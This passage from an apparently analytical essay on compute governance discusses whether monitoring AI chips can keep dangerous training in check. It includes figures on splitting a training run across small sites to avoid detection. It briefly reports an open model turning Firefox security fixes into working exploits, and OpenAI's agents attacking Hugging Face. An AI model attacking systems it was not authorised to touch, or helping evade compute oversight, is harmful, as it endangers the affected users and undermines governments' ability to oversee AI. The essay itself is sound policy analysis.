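Algorithmic progress would weaken this agreement. Developers could train dangerous models under the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. Eventually developers could also train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett concludes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued unabated, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

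He cites rates of 3x to 60x a year. In the 10,000-chip example, training would fit on one H100 after more than eight years at 3x, or a little over two at 60x.

Monitoring would get harder well before then. A state could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 sites with 5,000 each, if it could coordinate them over long distances. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to reveal the site. A state determined to break the agreement could afford to split the run even if that raised the cost by 30%.

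Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters of chips.

For these reasons, Barnett wants governments to be able to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. He thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would also have to limit research on better algorithms. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of leading researchers, but these interviews would achieve much less if AI did the research.

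Training powerful AI on a single consumer card, as in Barnett's example, may never be feasible. If the training needs at least 10²⁴ FLOP, a card doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take more than 300 years. But about 300 H100s could do it in 100 days, using roughly as much power as 300 homes. A minimum compute requirement could therefore rule out training on a gaming computer but still allow it on clusters that governments would find very hard to detect.

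Barnett gives no date for the point of no return and thinks governments may recognize it only after passing it. He recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated now, while most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.

### Advantages large developers keep

Pilz and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They think oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because those developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments and companies could prepare during the delay before others catch up.

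Large developers also have more compute to run their models. If two developers have equally good models but one has 1,000 times as many chips, it can run 1,000 times as many copies. It could use those copies to find and fix software flaws before an attacker discovers them, even after it has lost its lead in model quality.

This advantage is weaker where attack is easier than defense. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. The defenders had already found those flaws, so more compute to find flaws would not have helped. In biology, even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

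Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in 2026. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The ability to train powerful AI may also spread beyond large developers more slowly than the 10,000-chip example suggests, because some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs and do little for a developer with a few dozen chips. This wouldn't limit who can run the finished model, since anyone who downloads or steals it gets the full benefit of the large run that produced it.
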